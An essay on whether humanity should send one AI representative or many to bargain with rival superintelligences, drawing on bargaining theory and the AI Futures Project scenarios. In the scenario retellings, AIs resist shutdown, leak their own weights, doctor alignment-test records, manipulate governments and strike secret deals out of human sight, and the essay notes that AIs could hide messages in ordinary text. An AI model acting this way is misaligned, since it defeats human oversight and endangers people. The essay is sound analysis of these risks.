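# One AI Representative or Many: How Humanity Might Be Represented in Bargaining Among Superintelligences

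## What is superintelligence bargaining, and why would humans need a representative?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, including negotiation. Superintelligence bargaining is a hypothetical process in which several such AIs, with different makers and goals, agree on how to share resources and influence instead of fighting over them. It could only happen in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a multipolar scenario. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to part of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, explains this as a scenario where no single agent takes over the world.

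Some people who take this prospect seriously expect the AIs' deals to leave humans with nothing. One possible remedy is a representative, an AI that negotiates for humans and is aligned with its principals, the people or institutions it acts for. Aligned means roughly that it pursues what they want. Humanity might send one representative or several, each answering to a different nation, firm or faction. Nobody knows which would go better. No such bargaining has taken place, and very few people have written about this exact choice. Most of the relevant theory comes from economics, politics and history, and was written with human negotiators in mind.

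### Why deals might replace war

Suppose humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two eventually meet. The example comes from a Scott Alexander essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018) released with the half-joking excuse that Passover and April Fools' Day had coincided.

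Fighting is a poor option for both AIs. Either might lose, and even the winner will have used resources on weapons that it could have used for its own goals, such as making paperclips. The winner might also be left weak enough for a third party to destroy, or the loser might destroy everything as it loses. And if both can forecast the war well enough to agree that the paperclip AI would win 60% of the time, they have little disagreement left for a war to settle.

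The AIs could sign a treaty and divide the galaxies. Alexander describes a more attractive option, a values handshake, in which the AIs merge into a successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals, here 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks. The successor can put each resource to its best use without trading across a border, and it can respond to threats as a single agent.

The idea predates the essay. Dai (2008), in a mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of those costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when the people running an organisation don't share its owners' aims. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, presumably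 because a purpose-built successor would have no private aims.

Merging matters most where nobody can enforce a treaty. Suppose everyone knows that country A would beat country B nine times in ten, and that a war would cost each side a trillion dollars. They could both save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same 90% chance of winning. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway, which raises B's overall chance of defeat from 90% to 99%, so B would be foolish to agree. If the two countries merged, there would be no separate A left to break the agreement.

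It is much less certain that real AIs could do this than the story implies. Today's systems are neural networks, and whatever goals they have are not written as a formula that two parties could average. Two AIs might get round that by designing a successor together and checking how it behaves, but an AI that shows its code to a counterpart can also choose which code to show. Even with a formula, a successor that literally maximised 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks would make no thumbtacks if both used the same amount of metal, because every scrap scores higher as a paperclip. The parties would have to bargain over what the successor will actually do. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, also raised the possibility that two AIs that are rational by the standards of ordinary decision theory may refuse to merge into a third rational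 AI and yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one.

*Position: Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that an AI can be extremely good at solving fixed problems and still be bad at cooperating, because other agents keep adapting to what it does. On this view, cooperation depends on how everyone's strategies fit together, so no single agent can guarantee it by being clever. So although superintelligences would have strong reasons to avoid war, their ability to act on those reasons is a conjecture.

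### How a bargain divides the gains

Bargaining theory explains more exactly why the split is 60-40. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) surveys the approach that the mathematician John Nash began in 1950. Nash reduced a negotiation to the set of payoffs the parties could agree on and the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any one party can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

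The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. To see it at work, put the resources at stake at 100 and suppose that war would destroy 20 of them, leaving 80 for the winner. The paperclip AI wins with probability 0.6, so war is worth 48 to it on average, and 32 to the thumbtack AI. Those two numbers are the disagreement point. If the paperclip AI gets x in a deal, the other gets 100 − x, and the quantity to maximise is

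(x − 48)(68 − x).

That peaks at x = 58. Each side gets its war value plus half of the 20 that peace saves, so the split is 58-42. The split would be 60-40 if war destroyed nothing and 50-50 if it destroyed everything, since neither side could then expect anything from fighting.

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions:

- No other available deal would make one party better off without hurting another.
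- Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- Changing the units in which a party measures its payoffs does not change the deal.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen does not change the deal either.

The condition about units is useful here because there is no natural exchange rate between paperclips and human welfare. The condition about identical positions is easier to doubt. Dropping it allows weighted versions of the rule, which raise each party's gain to a power that represents its bargaining strength. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the split in the example above is exactly 60-40.

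Attitudes to risk also affect the outcome. Kıbrıs analyzes a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it, over the tariff the country will charge on EU goods. When both sides are indifferent to risk, the Nash solution sets the tariff halfway between their preferred levels. When the candidate country is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure thing to a gamble with the same average payoff, the tariff falls to a third of the way up the range, which benefits the EU. Humans bargaining for their survival would presumably be the risk-averse party, and a representative that faithfully shared their caution would have the same disadvantage.

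Nash's rule can serve as a forecast of what bargainers will do or as the advice a fair arbitrator would give. As a forecast, it is untested on superintelligences, and human negotiators do not always follow it. It is useful here mainly because it highlights the disagreement point, where the problems for humans begin.

### Why the deals might exclude humans

In Nash's framework, a party gets a share because the others need its consent. A rival here is a superintelligence in the bargaining whose goals no human group has set or endorsed. If the rivals can get everything they want without human consent, then humans are not a party to the bargain, and Nash's formula gives them nothing.

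In *AGI ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that if 20 superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, the natural outcome would be that they cooperate with each other and not with humanity. Yudkowsky's reason is that humans cannot reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence, so they can't take part in the schemes by which superintelligences would coordinate. Others who expect the same outcome have described in more detail how it might happen.

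The most exotic route to cooperation among AIs is similar reasoning. There are fewer ways to think well than to think badly, so very good reasoners may come to resemble one another, and each could then predict what the others will do by looking at itself. Caspar Oesterheld, following Douglas Hofstadter, uses the word superrationality for cooperating because one expects a similar reasoner to reach the same decision. AIs might cooperate this way even if human supervisors stopped them from talking. Two suspects who know each other well can sometimes give the police the same alibi without having discussed it, while a stranger arrested with them gives a different one and looks guilty. Humans would be in the stranger's position. This route has demanding conditions, however. Minds that reason alike can still want different things, and *Acausal trade*, an article on deals between parties who only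 predict one another, adds that the parties must be fairly close in power.

Superintelligences might learn to state their own goals precisely and verify each other's, which a values handshake requires. Humans can't do either, because nobody knows how to write down human values in a form that a machine could average with its own, or how to inspect an AI and be sure that it holds them. A rival superintelligence could in principle give humans the technique, but it would then have to share with one more claimant, and humans couldn't tell a real technique from a convincing fake.

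The remaining route is that the AIs can talk to each other much faster than they can talk to humans, which requires no unusual theory. Humans would be like a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations both want. A clever member of the tribe makes one nation a decent offer to guide it in return for protection. But between meetings with the tribe, the two nations meet each other many times. They trade hints about the offer, work out what the tribe is up to, and make each other counter-offers that the tribe never hears about and could not match. They can do this without feeling any loyalty to each other. AIs might even hold such meetings under human supervision, by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

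I find this last route the hardest to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the more speculative claims about code and convergent reasoning.

The historical record is mixed. Colonial powers divided up other people's land but also fought each other, and some native peoples did much better than others depending on whom they sided with.

Suppose, even so, that humans hold something a rival wants. The usual example is a paperclip AI locked in a box, whose keepers offer to release it in return for half the universe. They can't reliably tell what it intends, but they guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise. On average, they would get a quarter of the universe, which seems better than anything the next laboratory's AI is likely to offer, so they release it.

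The humans would also have released a traitor that looked the same from outside. Once free, the AI can see that its honesty made no difference to its release, and breaking its promise gets it twice as many paperclips. An AI that cares only about its own goals keeps a bargain when the other side's choice depends on whether it will keep its word, and the humans' choice doesn't depend on that if they are only guessing. Asking for less helps surprisingly little. Even if the humans asked for only one star system, perhaps a 10⁻²⁴ share of the resources within reach, the AI would need only about eighty coin tosses' worth of evidence that they couldn't check its honesty to justify breaking its promise, and it could get that evidence by watching them try and fail.

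The AI has a reason to make itself readable, since readable AIs could get released, but it has a stronger reason to seem readable while hiding something. People who understood its mind well enough to tell whether it was hiding something could probably build an AI that helped them without any bargain.

This argument is hard to fault if we accept its two strong premises, that the AI gives no weight to human welfare and that humans have no other leverage over it. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* objects that powerful agents with different goals often end up in mutualism, where each gets something from the other, or keep out of each other's way. *AI Rights for Human Safety* explores direct trade between humans and AIs under legal rights, though one of its authors concedes that conditions could change until no trade would benefit both sides. Trade seems most likely to stop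 benefiting both sides if a superintelligence can do everything humans do, better and more cheaply.

### An AI at the table for humans

Humans are slow, and they can't read an AI's mind or prove their own intentions to it. An aligned superintelligence would not necessarily have these limits. The proposal is that such an AI could bargain on humans' behalf if someone builds one that is roughly as capable as its rivals and either controls something they want or can block something they are trying to do. It could check the rivals' promises and make promises that they could check in turn.

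The proposal fails if any of those conditions fails. For example, an aligned AI without resources would have nothing to trade, even if its arguments were good. Humans would also still have to trust a mind they can't fully understand, although they would have built this one for the purpose and may have been able to study it before the negotiations began.

*The Polarity Problem* supposes that each new human-level AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned is about 65% among ten such AIs and about 88% among twenty. But the chances probably aren't independent, because laboratories copy each other's methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. And a single aligned AI among twenty would be only a minor party to the negotiation.

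The control that lets humans trust their representative may also keep it out of the deals it was supposed to join. Wei Dai describes this problem in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change how they work. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, or is corrigible in some other way. A rival would have reason to refuse to merge its goals into a successor that humans could switch off.

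### What "one" representative could mean

People who talk about a single AI acting for humanity could have any of four things in mind. They might mean one set of goals, so that whatever speaks for humans pursues the same aims everywhere. They might mean one negotiating voice, so that rivals have only one party to deal with. They might mean one running system, a single AI in operation, or else one mandate, a single grant of authority from everyone it acts for. These come apart quite easily:

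| Arrangement | Goals | Voices | Running systems | Mandates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model, each serving a different government | many | many | many | many |
| Several different AIs that humanity appoints jointly, with one spokesman | one | one | many | one |
| One AI that acts for two governments under separate contracts | two | two | one | two |
| National delegates with identical aims, each free to sign for its own country | one | many | many | many |

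The case of the copies is the most likely to mislead. There are many representatives on all four counts, though a newspaper might report that the same AI represents everybody. The copies share a design, including any flaw in it.

From here on, "a single representative" means one AI negotiator with a mandate to act for all of humanity. "Separate delegates" means several AI negotiators, each aligned with a different nation, firm or faction and free to make its own deals.

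In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) classify delegation by the number of human stakeholders, followed by the number of AI systems they give a task to. Single/single delegation involves one stakeholder and one AI, while single/multi involves one stakeholder and several AIs. A single representative for humanity would be multi/single delegation, because many stakeholders would rely on one AI, and separate delegates would be multi/multi. A government or company can count as one stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI to treat it like one person. They leave open when a group meets that condition, which matters for any delegate that claims to speak for a whole nation.

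Critch and Krueger also expect the number of powerful AIs to grow. Once someone has one, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree over how to use it. The creators can make money by selling copies, and other research groups will try to reproduce it. A single representative would have to withstand all of these pressures. Critch and Krueger find precedents for both hope and worry about whether people could manage many powerful AIs. Governments agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals within 14 years of the discovery of the damage. But competing trading algorithms helped cause the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, which none of their owners had planned.

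Hibbard (2015), a book titled *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* and first posted in 2014, gives the closest early statement of the choice between one superintelligent system and many, which it calls "a real dilemma". Many systems would interact in ways so hard to predict that nobody could be confident they would help humans. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, and whoever controlled it would be enormously tempted to abuse that power. Hibbard thinks that several AIs might decide to negotiate shared goals to protect the people they serve, much as humans form political and economic unions. If competing nations and companies can't agree on a shared system beforehand, each may build its own, and those barely able to do so may compromise on ethics to succeed.

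Hibbard was writing about AIs that all serve some group of humans. A rival in the negotiations changes both the case for sending many delegates and the case for sending one. It can offer one of several delegates a separate deal that leaves the others out. But a single negotiator is not automatically the stronger choice, because the economist John Harsanyi found that parties who merge into one bargainer can end up with less than they would have got separately, a result later writers call the joint-bargaining paradox.

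## How do published scenarios imagine such a negotiation?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has published three scenarios that address bargaining among very capable AIs. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, and in each an American AI makes a deal with a Chinese one. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of that scenario's assumptions and ends in a three-way deal. *AI 2040* sets out a plan under which humans might never need such a deal.

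The three scenarios are informed guesses written as stories. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote theirs one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and started over many times before they had a version they found plausible. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of ideas for further research, argues that a plan is more likely to hide difficulties or contradictions if nobody has ever worked through it concretely. Anyone writing a story about a negotiation has to decide who takes part, who hears about the result and who enforces it. The story can't show how likely any of this is, and every added detail makes it less likely to come true as told. The scenarios also have overlapping authors, so any agreement among them is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

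### How three AIs divide up space

Three AIs matter in the 2026 scenario. Elara-3, from the American company Elaris Labs, is aligned with its makers. Agent-4, from the American company OpenBrain, and Deep-2, from the Chinese company DeepCent, are misaligned and want resources for goals that no human chose. They aren't quite superintelligences yet, but Agent-4 already far outperforms top human experts at hacking, biology and much else.

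Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's rival AI studies the copy and decides to cooperate. The two AIs then spread hundreds of thousands of their instances through DeepCent's operations, so that neither can seize power without the other.

Meanwhile, the US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other's alignment. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has doctored its records and draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway.

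By then Agent-4 has smuggled out copies of itself. It leaks its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computing power can run it. Then it contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and tells them that the US shut it down because it refused to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the US even less, because the US is building a superintelligence that would reduce every other country to a client state. It adds that if they run it in their own datacentres, they can watch what it does and shut it down whenever they like. To leaders who seem open to temptation, it mentions that it could also help them personally.

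The US threatens sanctions against any country that hosts Agent-4. It offers countries that let American auditors inspect their large datacentres a share of a "Sovereign Compute Fund", made up of 15% of America's AI computing power, and a version of Elara-3 that they can adapt to their own needs. The closest allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany, France and Israel, also get seats on the Oversight Committee, a group of American officials and company leaders that makes the major decisions about AI. They can vote only on certain high-stakes questions, such as anything that might give the US a decisive advantage in a global conflict.

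The closest allies quickly accept, and some other countries take the computing power. But more than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and cautiously start using Agent-4. Their choice is understandable, because access to Elara-3 would leave them dependent on the US, which hasn't guaranteed them later models, while a copy of Agent-4 on their own machines seems to be under their control. But Agent-4 is a rival posing as their representative, and it secretly helps criminal gangs and terrorists so that desperate governments will give it more power.

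By December, Agent-4 and Deep-2 have access to much of the world's military technology, and Agent-4 is working with terrorist groups on biological weapons. An Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre, and Russia and China warn that further American progress in AI could justify a nuclear response. The US strikes back at Iran but goes no further, which avoids a world war that might have let the two AIs take over.

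Deep-2 and Agent-4 contact Elara-3 with no humans monitoring the conversation and propose a settlement. They care little about Earth, so they offer to let Elara-3 do as it likes there if it splits the rest of the universe with them. The three agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and Elara-3 will manage the other 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese Communist Party, which is far more powerful than any government hosting Agent-4.

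### Why the stronger side settles for a quarter

Elara-3 and the US would probably win a war, so a split based on strength alone would give them more than 25%. According to the AI Futures Project, they accept 25% because Elara-3 wants to avoid the death and destruction of a war and is risk-averse, like the humans it represents. Agent-4 and Deep-2 are closer to indifferent about risk. The US will soon overtake them if they do nothing, so they gain little by avoiding risk, and they value control of whole galaxies enough to risk annihilation for it.

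The scenario contains no formula for the split, but the Nash bargaining solution gives a rough idea of what it implies. Put all of space at 100, and treat Agent-4 and Deep-2 as one party. Shortly before the talks, they estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over the world, so a war is worth 10 to them on average. The human side can expect 90 from a war, minus H, where H stands for everything else the war would cost it, including the deaths and the risk of losing Earth. If the rivals get x in a deal, the quantity to maximise is

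(x − 10)(10 + H − x).

That peaks at x = 10 + H/2, so the rivals get 75 only if H is 130, which means the human side has to care more about the other costs of war than about all of space. Many people would, since those costs include losing their families and the galaxies are far away. If H were only 20, the rivals would get 20. Risk aversion about space itself would raise the rivals' share further.

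Several human delegates wouldn't obviously fix this, since each would presumably fear a war too. But the human side might have done better by stalling. The US has far more computing power, so its position improves with time as long as its opponents don't attack first. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario, thinks the US might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. The scenario's main author finds it plausible that the deal would collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. So the 50-25-25 split is best read as an illustration.

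### Who knows, and who enforces it

Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides that the deal is the only way forward. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the public part of the bargain, an AI arms control treaty. Nobody outside the highest levels of the US government learns about the division of space. That seems to exclude even the allies, although Elara-3 is holding a quarter of space partly for them. They also have seats on the Oversight Committee so that they can vote on decisions of this size.

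The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal. The three AIs remain separate, unlike the parties to a values handshake, and Consensus-1 acts like a government above them. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and factories need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, the signatories shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a better AI.

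Once Consensus-1 is in place, it replaces the ban on AI progress with a speed limit. Decades later, when humans and AIs go to space, it holds each party to its share. Even its designers are not entirely sure in advance that they have given it the right goals. The human leaders who agree to it know much less. They think the treaty is narrower than it is and can't check what the AIs tell them, and they have few alternatives apart from war. China's leaders don't realise that Deep-2 has betrayed them until Elara-3 helps overthrow them.

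### The two deals in *AI 2027*

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and China both continue with misaligned AIs. OpenBrain's Agent-5 and China's DeepCent-2 have different goals but agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries arm heavily.

In 2029, the AIs propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, also called Consensus-1, which they say will want America and China to flourish. The governments agree, and international monitors watch as the US swaps its AI for the new one. But the successor pursues a compromise between the goals of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, and human welfare isn't part of it. This is close to a pure values handshake. Both governments wrongly thought their AIs were negotiating for them. In 2030, Consensus-1 decides that humans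 are in its way and kills almost all of them with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts down its misaligned AI and eventually builds Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence. DeepCent-2, which is still misaligned, approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge and admits, in an easily deniable way, that it doesn't care about China at all. Safer-4 and the US are stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent of the resources.

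As in the 2026 scenario, the aligned AI tells the White House everything, while the misaligned one tells its government about a decoy peace treaty. A Consensus-1 enforces both the decoy and the real deal. US diplomats have already warned China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offered tests that could prove it. But China runs the tests on datacentres whose security DeepCent-2 may control, and finds nothing wrong. Lie detectors don't help either, because China wouldn't trust American ones and DeepCent-2 could sabotage Chinese ones. In 2030, protests in China lead to a bloodless coup and elections, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

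The human side is stronger than its opponents in both the slowdown ending and the 2026 scenario, yet it gets most of space in one scenario and a quarter of it in the other. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland worked on both. The difference suggests that the human share depends heavily on how much weight a writer gives the representative's fear of war.

| Ending | AIs aligned with humans | Principal | What humans get |
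|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | none | none | almost everyone dies |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Safer-4 | a committee of 10 to 20 American executives and officials | Earth and most of space, under American leadership |
| 2026 scenario | Elara-3 | the United States, and nominally its allies | Earth and a quarter of space, under American leadership |

None of these endings has two human-aligned AIs negotiating with a rival, so none tests whether several delegates would do better than one. They also don't include a single representative with a mandate from all of humanity. Safer-4 and Elara-3 are American delegates that end up deciding for everyone, because no other country has an aligned AI of its own. The committee in *AI 2027* mostly avoids the question of whether they have any right to do so. Its members wonder whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans, then move on to more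 urgent matters.

Each story arrives at one aligned AI by reducing competition among American companies. The 2026 scenario begins with three leading American companies, and its main author thinks that having more companies makes it more likely that at least one will succeed at alignment. But Elaris absorbs one competitor, and the President makes the other sell Elaris most of its computing power. In the slowdown ending, the President effectively closes the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. Critch and Krueger expected commercial and political pressure to increase the number of powerful AIs. In these stories, fear of misaligned AI and of losing to China reduces it instead, and the US ends up with one representative although nobody has asked whether one would bargain better than several.

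The 2026 scenario's author also tried an ending in which Consensus-1 upheld the interests of many nations, and another without Consensus-1. Both ran into problems, which the author doesn't specify. The author isn't sure whether this reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the situation. The author credits *AI 2027* for the idea of Consensus-1.

### What Plan A proposes instead

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the US and China agree to slow down, and each can verify that the other is complying. Companies publish their AI research, which lets dozens of them around the world catch up, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. If the agreement breaks down, the computing power built since it began is destroyed so that neither side can use it to race ahead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*,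 a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, adds that each country would regulate its own companies and be able to check on the others, with no single global regulator. Kokotajlo and the other authors give something like this a 5–20% chance of happening.

Scott Alexander wrote some of the Plan A scenario's text, but speaks only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario's extra time is mainly for solving alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. Alexander expects that each country with AIs would probably give them its own values, or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then resolve any conflicts by bargaining among themselves in ways humans couldn't follow.

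Plan A mostly tries to avoid creating rival AIs that humanity would have to bargain with. If the plan worked, there would be separate delegates, perhaps a great many, but every AI in the negotiation would answer to some group of humans. The AIs would then be left to settle disagreements between humans.

In Alexander's account, the US and China run the system, and other countries join as observers with almost no vote. The observers get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in exchange for following the rules. This is more than Brazil or India gets in the 2026 scenario, but the two strongest countries would still set the terms for everyone else during the years when the important choices are made. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, the AIs take final control of things like nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy.

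The scenario's epilogue gives individuals claims on resources in space, which they can sell. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that this could end like the privatisation of Russian industry, when ordinary people sold their shares cheaply and a few owners gained control. The essay would ban such sales. It also credits Plan A with the observation that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share of the future will spend the transition competing for power when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Separate delegates could create the same incentive if each nation or firm expected its own strength to set its share. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors said that humans should in practice mostly leave such questions to the AIs, but conceded that it may be very hard to make AIs wise enough to answer them.

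Plan A allows for some bargaining with a rival. For years, people would keep AIs of uncertain alignment in heavily guarded datacentres, and Alexander writes that humans should be prepared to trade with any that escape or nearly do. With two mutually suspicious superpowers and dozens of companies each running their own AIs, it isn't clear who would make the offer.

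## Does speaking with one voice win a larger share?

Bargaining theory only partly supports the idea that humanity would get more by bargaining together, as workers expect to when they form unions. Human delegates can get more by merging into a single representative if a rival needs only one of them to agree, but they can get more by staying separate if it needs the consent of all of them. Economists worked this out for firms, unions and countries, so applying it to superintelligences is an analogy.

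A small example shows both effects. One rival, R, and two human delegates, A and B, have 1 unit of resources to divide, and nobody gets anything without a deal.

### When the rival needs every delegate

Suppose a deal requires all three signatures. The three are in identical positions, so the Nash bargaining solution gives each of them 1/3, and the human side, A and B, gets 2/3 in total. If A and B merge, they become one of two bargainers and split 1/2 between them. Each then gets 1/4, a quarter less than before. This loss, which occurs even though the resources and everyone's wishes are the same, is Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox.

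Each party's power comes from its ability to refuse, and merging turns two possible refusals into one. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, treat a coalition as one institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. They conclude that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members when everyone must agree. Their rule still maximises a product of gains, but it first raises each person's gain to the power 1/n, where n is the size of that person's group. If A and B form a group and R bargains alone, the rule maximises R × √A × √B, which gives R 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, proved that five other solutions give the same answer in this kind of bargain, so the paradox doesn't depend on one formula.

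The equal split looks less plausible with more delegates. If 195 countries each sent one and R needed them all, the human side would get 195/196 of the resources, or about 99.5%, and merging would cut that to 50%. A rival that could get more than the remaining 0.5% by fighting would refuse the split. R has no such option in the example because everyone's disagreement point is set at zero.

Cautious bargainers lose a larger fraction of their share by merging than less cautious ones do. Imai's *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* considers three people splitting a dollar. One values every cent equally. For the other two, four times the money is worth only twice as much, which makes them averse to risk. The Nash solution gives 1/2 to the first person and 1/4 to each of the cautious two. If the cautious two appoint one of themselves to negotiate for both, their joint share falls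 from 1/2 to 1/3.

Imai doubts that a sensible coalition would accept this. If its members can sign any contract they like, they could agree to keep negotiating separately and pool the proceeds, which would spare them the worse result. They might even do better than before. In Imai's example, the cautious two can agree to pay one of them an amount that grows with the square of their joint winnings. That person then bargains as if indifferent to risk, and the pair get 2/3 of the dollar, enough for a suitable contract to leave both better off. Imai likens this to hiring a tough negotiator. For humanity, it would mean instructing a delegate to fear disaster less than the people it represents do, which is a lot to ask if the alternative to a deal is war.

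The paradox also gives members a reason to leave. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga's *Bargaining and membership* studies groups whose members can choose to stay or leave. Suppose three human delegates bargain as one with R, and R needs all of them. R gets 1/2 and each delegate gets 1/6. If one delegate leaves, there are three bargainers with 1/3 each. The delegate that left doubles its share entirely at R's expense, and the two that stayed still get 1/6 each. If a second delegate leaves, there are four bargainers with 1/4 each. A single representative would probably not last long in such a bargain unless its principals could not withdraw.

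### When the rival needs only one delegate

Now suppose that A and B each control a datacentre and R needs only one. R can produce the whole unit with either of them, while A and B can produce nothing without R. The Nash solution doesn't fit this case, because it assumes that any single refusal ends the deal. The Shapley value does fit. It imagines the parties joining one at a time, credits each with what its arrival adds, and averages over all the possible orders. There are six:

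| Order of joining | Whose arrival adds the 1 unit |
|---|---|
| R, A, B | A |
| R, B, A | B |
| A, R, B | R |
| A, B, R | R |
| B, R, A | R |
| B, A, R | R |

R completes the deal in four orders out of six, so it gets 2/3. A and B get 1/6 each, or 1/3 between them. If they merge, only two orders remain, and each side completes the deal in one of them, so the human share rises to 1/2.

If R needs both delegates, the Shapley value gives each party 1/3, as the Nash solution did, because whoever joins last completes the deal and each party is last in two of the six orders. Switching formulas therefore doesn't by itself explain the result above.

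Many economists would call 1/6 each optimistic. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by making its own deal. Suppose R offers A 0.15 and B 0.05 and keeps 0.8. R and B could drop A, still produce the whole unit and share A's 0.15 between them. R has the same option with either partner whenever the other gets a positive share, so the only division in the core gives R everything. If A and B merge, neither side can produce anything alone, so the core contains every division, from humans getting nothing to humans getting everything.

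Abreu and Manea (2024), in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*, reach a similar result by modelling the haggling itself. In their model, a seller bargains with buyers one at a time. If two buyers value a single item equally, a patient seller gets the item's full value. Their formula also gives the seller the full value with four items and five equal buyers, so the seller doesn't need a large surplus of buyers.

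Competition between buyers hurts them less when they are very unequal. Suppose one buyer values the only item at 1 and the other values it at less than 1/2. The seller then gets 1/2, the same as from an even split with the first buyer alone. By analogy, a delegate for a country with most of the world's computing power might gain little by merging with the delegate for a country that has hardly any.

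### When merging pays

*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives a general condition for when merging helps two parties in bargains where each party receives its Shapley value or some other average of what it adds over different orders of joining. Two parties are complementary to the extent that they add more together than the sum of what each adds alone. They gain by merging if the presence of other parties reduces this complementarity, and lose if the others increase it.

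Without R, A and B produce nothing, together or apart, so their complementarity is 0. If R needs both of them, each alone adds nothing to R, and together they add 1. Their complementarity rises to 1, so merging reduces their combined share. If R needs only one of them, each alone adds 1, and together they still add only 1. Their complementarity falls to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so merging increases their combined share.

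Segal also breaks a merger down into two rights that A might acquire over B's resource. Exclusion lets A stop others from using the resource but doesn't let A use it, while inclusion lets A use it but not stop B from using it too. If R needs only one delegate, exclusion accounts for the whole gain from merging. R can't go to B without A's permission, so the human share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Inclusion adds nothing in this case because R needs only one resource. If R needs both delegates, inclusion accounts for the whole loss from merging. A can supply everything R needs even if B refuses, so the human share falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

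This suggests that A and B could do better than merging if each could veto the other's deals but neither could sign for the other. R would then need both signatures even when it needed only one datacentre, so the human side would get 2/3. The veto would be hard to enforce when one of them has a tempting offer.

Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found that much the same distinction applies to trade unions. In their model, a firm has to reach agreements with two groups of workers, which first decide whether to organise jointly or separately. They organise jointly if the firm can substitute one group for the other, and separately if the groups are complementary. An airline needs both pilots and mechanics, so either group can stop the flights alone. If two groups of baggage handlers are interchangeable, neither can do so alone, and each would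 worry that the other might accept less.

Whether the groups are complementary may not settle the question in practice. *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions* (Upmann and Müller, 2013) models a union and a firm that bargain over the number of jobs as well as wages. It finds that a joint union leaves at least one group worse off than separate unions would, whether or not the groups are complementary. A joint union asks for less because it considers how each group's wage demands harm the other. If it maximises its members' total welfare, it may even leave one group with the ordinary market wage while the other gets a large premium. Upmann and Müller use this to explain why German pilots, doctors and train drivers insisted on negotiating for themselves, and why employers opposed them. A single representative for humanity could similarly sacrifice one nation to benefit the rest.

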